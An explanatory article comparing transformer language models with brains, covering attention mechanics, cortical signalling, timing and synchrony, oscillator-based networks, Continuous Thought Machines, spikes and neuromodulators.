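# How transformer language models differ from biological neural systems

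## How a transformer and a brain each process information

A transformer language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A brain is an organ of living cells that takes in signals from the senses and the rest of the body and drives behaviour. Both are networks of many units that affect one another through connections of varying strength, and experience changes those strengths. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron, the brain's signalling cell, as a logic device that either turns on or does not. Their account of how such cells could calculate was in effect the first artificial neural network.

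Engineers have kept the idea that a network stores what it learns in its connections, but have left out most other biological detail. Researchers disagree about how much the missing detail matters, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each system does with an input.

### One sentence through a transformer

Researchers at Google designed the transformer for machine translation. The version in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Many modern language models keep only the decoder. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path through such a model as an embedding, then a stack of identically built blocks (the layers), then an "unembedding" that turns the result back into tokens.

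Software first cuts a text such as "The bird sang" into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The original 2017 English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, while Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 160,000, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. Suppose that each word is one token. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) set during training. The 2017 model used 512 numbers per token. The attention step described next does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues also added to each embedding a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends on the token's position.

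The three vectors then enter the first layer, which begins with self-attention. From each vector the layer computes three shorter ones, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying it with three matrices of weights. To find how much the position of "sang" should draw on the position of "bird", the layer takes the dot product of the first position's query and the second's key, meaning that it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

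softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

Let d be 64, as in the original model, and let the query for "sang" have dot products of 16 with the key for "bird", 8 with its own key and 0 with the key for "The". Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total, 11.11. The resulting weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for "sang" is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the values were (1, 0) for "bird", (0, 1) for "sang" and (1, 1) for "The", the output would be about (0.76, 0.33). Without the division by √d, the scores would be 16, 8 and 0, and "bird" would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that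 such lopsided weights make the gradients used in training extremely small.

When a language model computes attention for a token, it sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so "bird" can draw on "The" and on itself but not on "sang". Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and Kimi K3 has 96. Elhage and colleagues describe a head as moving information from one token's position to another's.

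The second half of a layer, the feed-forward step, processes each position separately. In the original transformer, its formula is FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. It expands the 512 numbers at each position to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and converts the result back to 512 numbers. The weights are the same at every position but differ between layers.

Both steps add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it, with some rescaling to keep the numbers in range. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer writes to it stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The original decoder had six layers, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 96, and Kimi K3 has 93.

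After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which completes the forward pass. Separate software then draws one token from the distribution, perhaps "loudly", appends it to the text and runs the network again on "The bird sang loudly". In practice, engineers store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, which doesn't change the result.

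Recent models depart from this textbook design. Kimi K3 divides most of its feed-forward steps into 896 "experts", and each token passes through 16 chosen experts and two shared ones. In 69 of its 93 layers, it uses a variant of attention that needs less computation. It also replaces the plain running total with selective retrieval of earlier layers' results. A claim that transformers cannot do something may therefore be true of the 2017 design but not of a later transformer.

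### One signal through a cortex

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has six layers of cells. Anatomists call these layers laminae, and they have little to do with the layers of a transformer. When a reader looks at the first letter of "bird", cells in the retina send spikes to the thalamus, deep in the brain. The thalamus relays the signal along fibres that end mostly in lamina 4 of the primary visual cortex.

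At the end of each fibre is a synapse, a junction where an arriving spike releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, that pushes the voltage of the next cell slightly up or down. Most of these junctions sit on the receiving cell's dendrites, the branches that collect its input. Dendrites do more than add. In the large cells of lamina 5, input to the far tips of the dendrites, much of it from areas further up the hierarchy, can change how strongly the cell responds to input near its base, according to König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*. If the combined voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike of its own, which travels down its output fibre, the axon, to a large number of further synapses. Below the threshold it sends nothing. (The exact moment of a spike may itself carry information.)

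From lamina 4, activity spreads to laminae 2 and 3, then sideways to neighbouring patches of cortex, to other areas, and down to laminae 5 and 6, which send output to deeper parts of the brain. Many signals also travel in the opposite direction. In anatomical counts, input from the thalamus accounts for only 10–15% of the synapses on the cells that receive it, and most of the others come from within the cortex. König and Negrello describe an area passing on a quick first estimate while slower signals from higher areas are still refining it. In a standard transformer, by contrast, layer 40 cannot change what layer 10 has computed for the same token. Layer 40's results reach layer 10 only through the token that the software samples and feeds back in.

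Cells deep in the brain also release neuromodulators, such as dopamine and acetylcholine, over wide areas. These chemicals alter how whole populations of neurons respond and how readily their synapses change, so the same circuit behaves differently in a sleepy animal than in a frightened one.

### Rough sizes

The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that number to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that so small a sample supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he found using the same method examined the brains of five elderly women and supports an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. *The uniqueness of the human brain* places about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, though the studies it reviews range from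 7 to 32 billion.

Estimates of the number of synapses are even less certain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse belongs to two cells. Commonly quoted averages range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, so a brain with 86 billion neurons would have 43 to 430 trillion synapses.

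For language models, the corresponding number is the count of parameters, nearly all of them weights. Developers disclose it mainly for models whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, meaning they are used to process any one token. Its predecessor had 1 trillion, with 32 billion active, according to *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion, with 49 billion active, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Smaller models can come close to larger ones on some tasks. The model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters, with 23 billion active, and ranks first or second among open models on most coding and agent benchmarks.

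On these figures, Kimi K3 has from less than 1% to about 7% as many weights as a human brain has synapses. This comparison is hard to interpret because a weight is a single number that the network reuses at every position in a text, while a synapse is a physical structure in one place with its own chemistry. Raw counts don't track ability among brains either. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, and that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

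### What exactly is being compared

People who say that "a transformer" lacks some feature of brains may have any of four things in mind.

- The architecture is the wiring plan: which operations occur, in what order and in how many layers.
- The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the probability given to the token that really came next.
- The trained model is the architecture together with one particular set of weights.
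- The product is the trained model plus the software round it, which may store notes, search the web or run code.

Some odd behaviour that looks like a fault of the architecture comes from the training objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Ku, Campbell and colleagues attribute the gap to next-token prediction, since 30 presumably appears more often than 29 in ordinary text. Nothing in the attention formula favours round numbers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The objective can also change while the architecture stays the same. Bai and colleagues trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, then trained the same network with reinforcement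 learning, which rewards whole answers or completed tasks.

It is also easy to confuse a model with the product built around it, which may include tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Hugging Face lists Kimi K3 at 43.5% without tools and 56.0% with them, using the same weights. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it can run a program, because the network itself has no clock.

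Memory within a conversation works similarly. In an example from the Kimi K3 model card, the model lists five numbers in its reasoning, which the user need not see, and gives the user three. If the user then asks for the other two, the model can supply them only if the software has put the earlier reasoning back into its input. Kimi (2026), the Moonshot brand behind the model, warns that output may become highly unstable if the software omits this reasoning. Such a failure is a poor test of the model's memory because the fault is in the surrounding program.

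A brain's architecture can't be separated from what it has learned, as a transformer's can. Growth and experience shape the brain's wiring together, and nobody can copy one person's synapses into another person's cortex. The fairest comparisons are probably between a bare model and an unaided person, and between a product built on a model and a person with a notebook and a telephone.

### Marr's levels

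Differences between a transformer and a brain can be sorted using the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying anything that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its information and what steps it follows. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

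One of Marr's examples, which Ku and colleagues retell, is a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the items are rung up in, and this expectation follows from arithmetic alone. A register built from gears and one built from chips can therefore produce the same total for every purchase, even though they may use different algorithms, one adding in decimal and the other in binary. The same algorithm can also run on different machinery. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, gives the example of a sorting procedure that might be carried out in Python on a laptop or by someone with a stack of index cards.

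Brains use spikes and chips use stored numbers, but that does not by itself show that the two calculate differently. Similar activity does not show that they calculate in the same way, either. In *Lost in Translation*, Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues (2024) point out that the internal activity of language models correlates with recordings from human brains. This holds for models that use only earlier words, models that use the words on both sides, and older recurrent networks, with no agreement on which fits best. Because these networks work in different ways, the correlation cannot show which network's method the brain shares. Tosato and colleagues would put more trust in interventions. If damaging or stimulating comparable parts of the two systems had comparable effects, that would be evidence of a common algorithm.

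Two systems can differ at one of Marr's levels and match at another, but a hardware difference sometimes affects function too. For example, a cash register with hardware so slow that it took an hour to add up a bill would not do its job properly. It is also not obvious which level a given feature belongs to. Ku and colleagues put the weights and units of a trained network at the implementation level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes earlier work that applied Marr's levels to the learning process instead, treating the training procedure as the algorithm and the architecture as part of the implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* objects that Marr's bottom level combines a system's causal structure, the functions that keep an organism going, and the organism's coupling with its surroundings. A difference described as "mere implementation" could therefore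 involve any of the three.

### Two starting positions

Those who think the differences are deep deny that brain processing can be separated into levels. Milinkovic and Aru defend a version of this view called biological computationalism. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* summarizes their view that brains mix discrete and continuous computation, and that processes at different scales depend on one another and on the living material, partly because this saves energy. If this is right, the brain's algorithm can't be separated from its tissue and run elsewhere. However, their claim is about consciousness, and it leaves open whether a quite different system could match what brains do. The Transmitter's essay describes transformers as strikingly unlike brains, with no recurrence or internal dynamics, but still concludes that intelligence doesn't require a brain-like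 design.

The opposing view is that the organisation of the processing matters far more than the material that carries it out. *Biological computation* (Milinkovic and Aru, 2026) calls this position computational functionalism. König and Negrello offer the most concrete case for something like it, though they make no claim about consciousness. They treat a column of cortex, a small vertical block of cells through all six cortical layers, as the counterpart of a token. Signals from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 supply the values, sideways connections between columns supply the keys, and feedback arriving in layer 1 supplies the queries. Dendrites that respond strongly only when two kinds of input coincide would do the multiplying.

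König and Negrello call this mapping speculative and do not claim that the cortex computes a softmax. They think the two systems may share a pattern in which context controls how much of each signal gets through. They treat the recurrent loops in a cortical column as a fixed transformation during each computation and leave how activity changes over time for later work. This simplification is reasonable for a mapping, but the mapping cannot be evidence that timing is a minor detail, because it assumes that from the start.

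## Timing: clocked layers and unsynchronised neurons

"Synchronous" can refer to two separate properties. Transformers have clocked updating, in which all the units of one stage update together and the next stage waits for them. Brains do not have clocked updating, but they do have neural synchrony, which transformers lack. In neural synchrony, groups of cells fire at the same moments, often in a rhythm.

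### Clocks and delays

A transformer uses clocked updating. Layer 2 cannot process a position in a text until layer 1 has finished with that position and with every earlier position it draws on. If some chips finish their share of the multiplications early, the software holds their results until the rest are ready. The model therefore gives the same probabilities on a fast processor as on one a hundred times slower.

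Each neuron fires without waiting for the others, and its spike then takes time to travel. At 10 metres per second, a plausible speed for a fibre with an insulating sheath, the spike covers 10 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. In a thin fibre without a sheath, it may travel at only 1 metre per second and take 100 milliseconds. These delays can affect whether a cell fires. Two inputs that arrive within a few milliseconds of each other may push it over its threshold, whereas the same inputs 50 milliseconds apart would not, because the effect of the first would have faded.

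Running on a clock probably doesn't by itself limit what a system can compute, since clocked computers routinely simulate unclocked neurons by dividing time into very short steps. But such a simulation has to represent elapsed time, and a standard transformer has no variable for it. The sine and cosine values that the 2017 transformer design adds to its embeddings encode each token's position in the text, not elapsed time.

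Researchers can still measure synchrony in a transformer. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) treated each generated token as one moment. They recorded 128 activation values in GPT-2-medium over 256 tokens, kept only the slow fluctuations and calculated how closely these rose and fell together. An index based partly on how much that agreement varied was higher when the model worked through an explanation than when it repeated a phrase. They note that time counted in tokens does not map directly onto physiological time. A filter like theirs will also extract an oscillation from almost any fluctuating series, so the finding is weak evidence that GPT-2 has rhythms, let alone that it uses them.

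### Binding by synchrony

The best-known proposal for what neural synchrony does is that it solves the binding problem. When someone sees a red square beside a blue circle, cells for red, blue, square and circle are all active, and the brain must also record that the red goes with the square. In 1981 the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that cells responding to features of the same object fire in step with one another and out of step with cells responding to other objects.

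Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues reported supporting evidence in 1989. They recorded from sites up to 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex of cats, where the cells responded to separate parts of the scene. When one long bar swept across both parts, the two groups fired in synchrony at roughly 40 to 60 cycles per second. Two short bars moving in the same direction produced weaker synchrony, and two moving in opposite directions produced none. Singer and Gray developed the idea into a general account of vision in 1995.

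In *Synchrony Unbound* (1999), Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon criticised the hypothesis that the brain binds features together by synchronous firing. Their most basic objection was that synchrony could at best label features as belonging together, and the hypothesis does not explain how the visual system works out which ones do. They also doubted that a cell could detect the label. A cell with 1,000 active inputs, each firing 50 times a second, receives about 500 spikes every 10 milliseconds, so many coincide by chance. Finally, much of the evidence came from the primary visual cortex, where cells respond to small patches of the scene, but patients who mix up the colours and shapes of objects typically have damage at a much later stage of visual processing, in the parietal lobe.

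Later experiments mostly went against the hypothesis that cells representing the same object fire in synchrony. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner showed monkeys two overlapping gratings that look like either one moving pattern or two surfaces sliding over each other. Synchrony between cells in a motion area did not depend on which of these the display suggested. In 2010 Supratim Ray and John Maunsell found that the frequency of the fast rhythm in the primary visual cortex changes with contrast, which would make it hard for cells to synchronise when they respond to parts of an object that differ in contrast. Pieter Roelfsema concluded in a 2023 review that the cells representing an object stand out because they fire faster and need not synchronise.

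Synchrony can still matter elsewhere. In 1997, Mark Stopfer and colleagues used a drug to abolish it among smell-processing cells in honeybees. The bees could still tell very different odours apart, but not similar ones. The binding hypothesis also has a successor, known as communication through coherence. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (Hays, 2026) summarises it as the idea that two groups of cells communicate effectively when their rhythms align and are in effect disconnected when they don't. Rhythm would then route signals, roughly as attention does in a transformer. The idea remains contested, partly because one area's signals can produce a matching rhythm in another area simply by arriving there, which would make the alignment a result of communication and not its cause.

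Transformers also face the binding problem, and they solve it without synchrony, whether or not the brain needs it. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models keep track of who lives where in a short text. They found that the models add a matching component, or tag, to the vectors for a person and that person's city. Swapping the tags made the models swap the cities in their answers.

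### The Kuramoto equation

Most attempts to build synchrony into artificial networks start from an equation that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto devised for coupled oscillators. In the standard form, which Hays gives, there are N oscillators, and each has a phase θ, its current position in its cycle:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The left side is the speed at which oscillator i moves through its cycle. ωᵢ is its natural frequency, the speed it would have alone. The sum runs over all the oscillators, and each contributes the sine of its phase lead over oscillator i. An oscillator slightly ahead contributes a positive number and speeds i up, while one slightly behind slows it down. K sets the strength of this pull.

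Two oscillators with natural frequencies of 40 and 42 cycles per second differ by about 12.6 radians per second, the unit used in the equation. If K is 25.2, the pull offsets this difference once the faster oscillator is 30 degrees ahead, because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5. Both then run at 41 cycles per second, about 2 milliseconds apart. If K is below 12.6, the pull is always too weak to offset the difference, and the oscillators keep drifting past each other.

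For larger groups, researchers draw each phase as an arrow of length 1 on a circle and average the arrows. The length of the average, r, is close to 1 when the group is synchronised and close to 0 when the phases are scattered. In a very large group whose natural frequencies are distributed symmetrically around a single peak, synchrony appears only once the coupling strength K exceeds 2/(πg(0)), where g(0) is the height of that peak. The more the natural frequencies vary, the stronger the coupling has to be.

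### Serial depth

Timing also limits how many steps can follow one another. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to do anything, while people make many complex judgements in a few hundred. Such a judgement therefore has to fit into about 100 successive steps, however many cells work in parallel at each one. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and found that, about 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, brain activity differed depending on whether it contained an animal. That leaves time for only 30 steps of 5 milliseconds each.

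A transformer's number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take per token. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, which is close to 100 only by coincidence, since a layer and a neuron's response are quite different amounts of work. More importantly, the brain can take longer over a hard case, while a standard transformer uses the same number of layers for every token. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues showed monkeys images of objects that the feed-forward vision networks of the time failed to recognise, along with images those networks could handle. The activity that identified the object emerged in the monkeys' visual cortex about 30 milliseconds later for the difficult images, which suggests extra rounds of processing in recurrent circuits.

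A transformer can perform more sequential steps by writing text. Suppose a model has 80 layers. When it reads a 1,000-token prompt, it processes all the positions in parallel, so the longest chain of layers that each depend on the one before is still 80. When it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each new token depends on the final result for the previous one, so the chain can reach 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 layers. A person taking 5 milliseconds per step would need almost seven minutes to complete that many steps. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) describe such intermediate text as a form of recurrence.

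In this loop through the text, each choice among Kimi K3's 160,000 vocabulary entries can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas feedback in the brain can carry a whole pattern of activity. The model can also read stored keys and values from earlier tokens, but at any layer these hold only what lower layers had computed. The chain does not always reach 80,000. If the extra tokens were fixed in advance, for example as a row of dots, no result would pass from one to the next and the chain would stay at 80.

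William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have worked out formally what the extra steps add. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), they considered transformers with a fixed number of layers that store numbers to a precision growing only with the logarithm of the input's length. Everything such a transformer can compute in one pass falls within a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Keeping track of the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is probably outside the class. (The "probably" reflects a standard assumption in complexity theory.)

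*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the analysis to models that write intermediate tokens before they answer. If the number of these tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little to what the model can solve. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve any problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups problem. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are the ones an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a small change to how the transformer rescales its vectors.

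These theorems establish which computations some setting of the weights could perform, but not whether training would find that setting. Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Memory Machines*, trained a range of networks to report whether a string of up to 40 bits had even or odd parity. All did well except the transformer and a recurrent variant of it. Regan and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's limited ability to track a changing state. However, circuits in TC⁰ can compute parity, so the TC⁰ bound can't be the reason, and the obstacle here seems to lie in learning.

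### Repeating layers without writing

A looped transformer gains further depth by sending its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that the number of loops need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length to handle tasks like the five cups, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of loops. The same year, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers, of which it repeats the middle four. With 32 repetitions, a token goes through 132 layers. The model did better on mathematics problems as the repetitions increased.

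Looping is a useful control because it copies the brain's recurrence but nothing else about its timing. If a network with rhythms or several timescales does better than an ordinary transformer, the reason may be that it took more steps.

That appears to be what happened with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence published in 2025. It has one recurrent module that updates quickly and another that updates slowly, which its designers compared to fast and slow rhythms in the brain. With 27 million parameters, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%.

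The two timescales seem to have contributed little to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's performance. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured the model's score on its hidden puzzles at 32% and then tested its components. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about 5 percentage points. An outer loop that returns the model's draft answer to it for revision had a much larger effect, and allowing one revision instead of none raised the score by 13 points. A few months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published a model that kept the revision and dropped the hierarchy. It used one network with two layers and 7 million parameters, and scored about 45% on the benchmark's public puzzles, compared with 40.3% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. On a set of very hard Sudokus, it solved 87%, compared with 55% for the Hierarchical Reasoning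 Model.

### Networks of oscillators

Sudoku is also the clearest test of oscillators. In *Solving Sudoku Using Oscillatory Neural Networks*, Porfir, Haverkort and colleagues (2025) gave each cell of the grid an oscillator whose phase represents a digit, and set the connections to enforce the rules. Their system beat a Hopfield network, an older design that also settles into a solution, particularly on puzzles with up to 20 blanks. It did worse as the puzzles became more ambiguous.

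The network in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) learns its connections instead. Each unit is an arrow of fixed length that rotates in several dimensions. In place of the single coupling strength K, every pair of units has its own learned coupling, which can pull the two together or push them apart. Miyato and colleagues trained this network, as well as an eight-block transformer and a looped version of self-attention without oscillators, on Sudokus with 31 to 42 digits filled in, then tested all three on harder ones with 17 to 34.

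| Network | Harder puzzles solved | With more steps at test time | With more steps and a choice among 4,096 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 5.2% | – | – |
| Looped self-attention | 14% | 34% | – |
| Oscillators | 17% | 52% | 89.5% |

Before the extra steps, the oscillators were only 3 points ahead of the looped network. They then improved more with the extra steps, which is the best evidence here that synchronising dynamics can help. The final gain came from running the network from 4,096 random starting points and keeping the answer with the lowest "energy", a number that falls as the arrows line up in the way their connections favour. A majority vote among the attempts did not help, so the energy does help identify the right answer. The looped network has no such measure for choosing between answers, but 89.5% from 4,096 attempts is still not comparable with 34% from one.

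The oscillators also separated the objects in an image better than their non-oscillating counterparts did on every dataset where Miyato and colleagues compared them. Von der Malsburg had this task in mind for synchrony. Miyato and colleagues expect the design to do poorly on memory tasks, because an arrow of fixed length can't represent that something is absent, which a real neuron can do by staying silent.

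The evidence from language is thinner. In *Kuramoto Attention*, Nunley (2026) turned each token's vector into a set of phases. Softmax still sets the weight of each earlier token, but each phase then moves towards the weighted average phase of those tokens, as the Kuramoto equation prescribes. Nunley trained this model and ordinary transformers of equal size on Wikipedia text and on computer code, and scored them by the average number of bits needed to encode each byte, so lower is better. At 1 million parameters the transformer was ahead, by about 0.02 on Wikipedia and 0.013 on code. At 5 million the oscillator model was ahead on code, with 1.127 against 1.137. On Wikipedia it had a better median but a worse mean because one of its six runs went badly.

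At these sizes, synchrony looks like a workable substitute for the usual attention step, with no clear advantage over it. The standard transformer uses an ordinary learned projection instead of Nunley's synchronising step and does about as well. Putting such a projection into the oscillator model made it worse, raising its score by 0.25, probably because the parts of Nunley's design depend on one another.

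Some of these designs use the mathematics of synchrony without simulating oscillations over time. Hays derives attention weights from the state that a pair of Kuramoto oscillators would eventually reach, and calculates that state directly in one pass. All of these networks, including those that run through successive steps, update their units together on a clock. They test neural synchrony, or something like it, but don't show whether unclocked updating has any benefit of its own.

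### Continuous Thought Machines

*Continuous Thought Machines*, by Darlow and colleagues at the company Sakana AI, introduces a model designed to restore timing. The model processes even a still image over a series of internal steps, or ticks. At each tick, a shared network combines the outputs of all the neurons with what attention has retrieved from the input. Each neuron then applies its own small network to its recent inputs, typically the last 10 to 100, to produce its next output.

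The machine does not read its answer from the neurons' current state. It reads it from how pairs of neurons have behaved together so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, the value for neurons i and j at tick t is

Sᵢⱼ = Σ e^(−r(t−τ)) zᵢ(τ) zⱼ(τ)

where zᵢ(τ) is neuron i's output at tick τ, the sum runs over all ticks up to t, and r is a learned rate at which older ticks lose weight. If both neurons produce 1, −1, 1 over three ticks and r is zero, the products add up to 3. If one of them produces −1, 1, −1 instead, they add up to −3. The designers call this quantity synchronisation and use it both to give answers and to direct attention.

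On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the machine classified 72.47% correctly, which Darlow and colleagues do not present as competitive. It did better on tasks with many dependent steps. In one, it had to produce the first 100 moves through a maze of 39 by 39 squares, with no information about where each part of the image was. It succeeded on long routes, while the best LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, began to fail after about 20 moves. In another test, the machine received 64 values at once and had to give the running parity at each position. Some versions with 75 or 100 ticks reached 100% accuracy, though results varied a good deal between runs. The best LSTM reached 67%.

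Part of that gap comes from training. The LSTMs became unstable with more than 10 ticks on the parity task. In later tests by Regan and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory, LSTMs handled parity well when the bits arrived one at a time. The Continuous Thought Machine again did better on mazes in those tests, but its results varied widely between training runs. Over three runs, it solved 37.4% of mazes with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, against 2.7% for an LSTM and 0.7% for a transformer. All three scored between 89.4% and 89.7% on a 100-category version of ImageNet. On a task that required inferring a mathematical function from 20 examples, the transformer got 29.75% of the answers right and the Continuous Thought Machine 8.78%.

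Darlow and colleagues compared the Continuous Thought Machine with versions that lacked either the private neuron networks or the synchronisation, and with an LSTM that had synchronisation added. They concluded that performance depends on combining the two components. Regan and colleagues ran a similar test on a successor model that adds a long-term memory. It solved 61.6% of mazes, and 2.1% when they replaced the Continuous Thought Machine at its core with an LSTM. Both versions had 50 ticks, so the number of ticks can't explain the difference. But the replacement removed several features at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of synchronisation.

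In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) tested synchronisation directly in the trained ImageNet model. Darlow and colleagues had already reported that only 3 of the 8,196 neuron pairs behind its answers had learned a meaningful decay rate. When the decay rate r is zero, the order of the ticks does not change the sum above. Hannagan fed the recorded states to the readout in random order, and accuracy stayed at 0.72. Freezing the neurons after the fourth tick, so that the readout kept adding the same state, cut accuracy to 0.28. The final readout therefore depends on having varied states and on which neurons are active together, but not on the order in which this happens, even though precise timing inspired the design.

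The model also produces slow waves of activity that resemble travelling waves in the cortex. Hannagan traced them to a sequence of states that is largely the same for every image. The way the model's attention moves around an image is also mostly the same from one image to the next. When each image received the attention queries computed for a different image, accuracy fell only from 0.723 to 0.675. These results all come from one trained image classifier, and the Continuous Thought Machine has shown no advantage over simpler networks in image classification. In the maze model, about 3% of neuron pairs do give more weight to recent ticks, so the order may matter more there.

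## Signals: spikes, chemicals and vectors

Neurons signal with spikes and chemicals, while the layers of a transformer pass on vectors of graded numbers. Engineers have built language models that convert such numbers into spikes, so researchers can ask whether spikes add to a system's abilities or only reduce its energy use.

### Spikes and vectors

A neuron either fires a spike or doesn't, and its spikes are all about the same size, so a single spike cannot show whether a stimulus was strong or weak. Neurons signal strength by how often they fire, how soon they fire, or how many fire together. Barn owls rely on spike timing to locate a mouse in the dark. They compare when spikes from the two ears arrive, and a difference of a few tens of microseconds is enough.

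In a transformer, every entry in a vector can take a range of positive and negative values, and each layer passes on the whole vector for every position. Brain activity is much sparser. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses an average of 0.7 spikes per second for a human neuron. At that rate, fewer than one neuron in a hundred fires in any 10 milliseconds. Recent transformers such as Kimi K3 are sparse in a coarser way, because each token passes through only a few of their expert subnetworks, but the output vector is just as dense.

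Brains also use graded signals. Most cells in the retina, including those that detect light, never fire spikes and instead signal with smoothly varying voltages. These voltages fade over about a millimetre, which hardly matters in the retina because it is thinner than that. A spike regenerates as it travels, so it reaches the end of even a metre-long axon at full strength. At least part of the reason neurons use spikes is therefore to carry signals over long distances rather than to compute.

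Brains and transformers also route signals differently. An axon reaches the same synapses from one moment to the next, whatever the brain is doing. Self-attention recalculates for each input how much every position draws on every earlier one, although the matrices that produce the queries and keys stay fixed. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (Garavaglia and Giunti, 2026) describes this as one component's output setting another component's weights, whereas an ordinary connection only supplies the other component's input. A brain could do something similar without new wiring if some signals changed how strongly others are transmitted.

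### Neuromodulators

Neuromodulators change how responsive neurons are across whole regions. Glutamate, the cortex's main excitatory transmitter, opens channels at one synapse for a few milliseconds. Dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine act mostly through slower receptors, for seconds or longer, and often spread beyond where they are released. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of tens of thousands of cells in the human brainstem, supplies noradrenaline to nearly the whole cortex. So few cells can't signal billions of others individually, but they can make them all more or less responsive.

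In crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons control the rhythmic movements of the stomach. When Eve Marder and other researchers applied different neuromodulators to this circuit, the same wiring produced different rhythms. Some cells switched from firing in one rhythm to firing in another. Knowing every connection was therefore not enough to predict what the circuit would do.

A standard transformer has no separate channel of this kind. The software can divide all the scores before the final softmax by one number, the temperature, but this affects only the choice of token, not the earlier layers. An instruction at the start of a prompt, such as "answer as a cautious lawyer", can influence every later sentence, but it does so through ordinary attention, like any other tokens in the context. Researchers have also shifted a model's tone or topic by adding the same vector to the residual stream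 at every position, so the architecture can evidently respond to a global signal even though it has no dedicated part that produces one.

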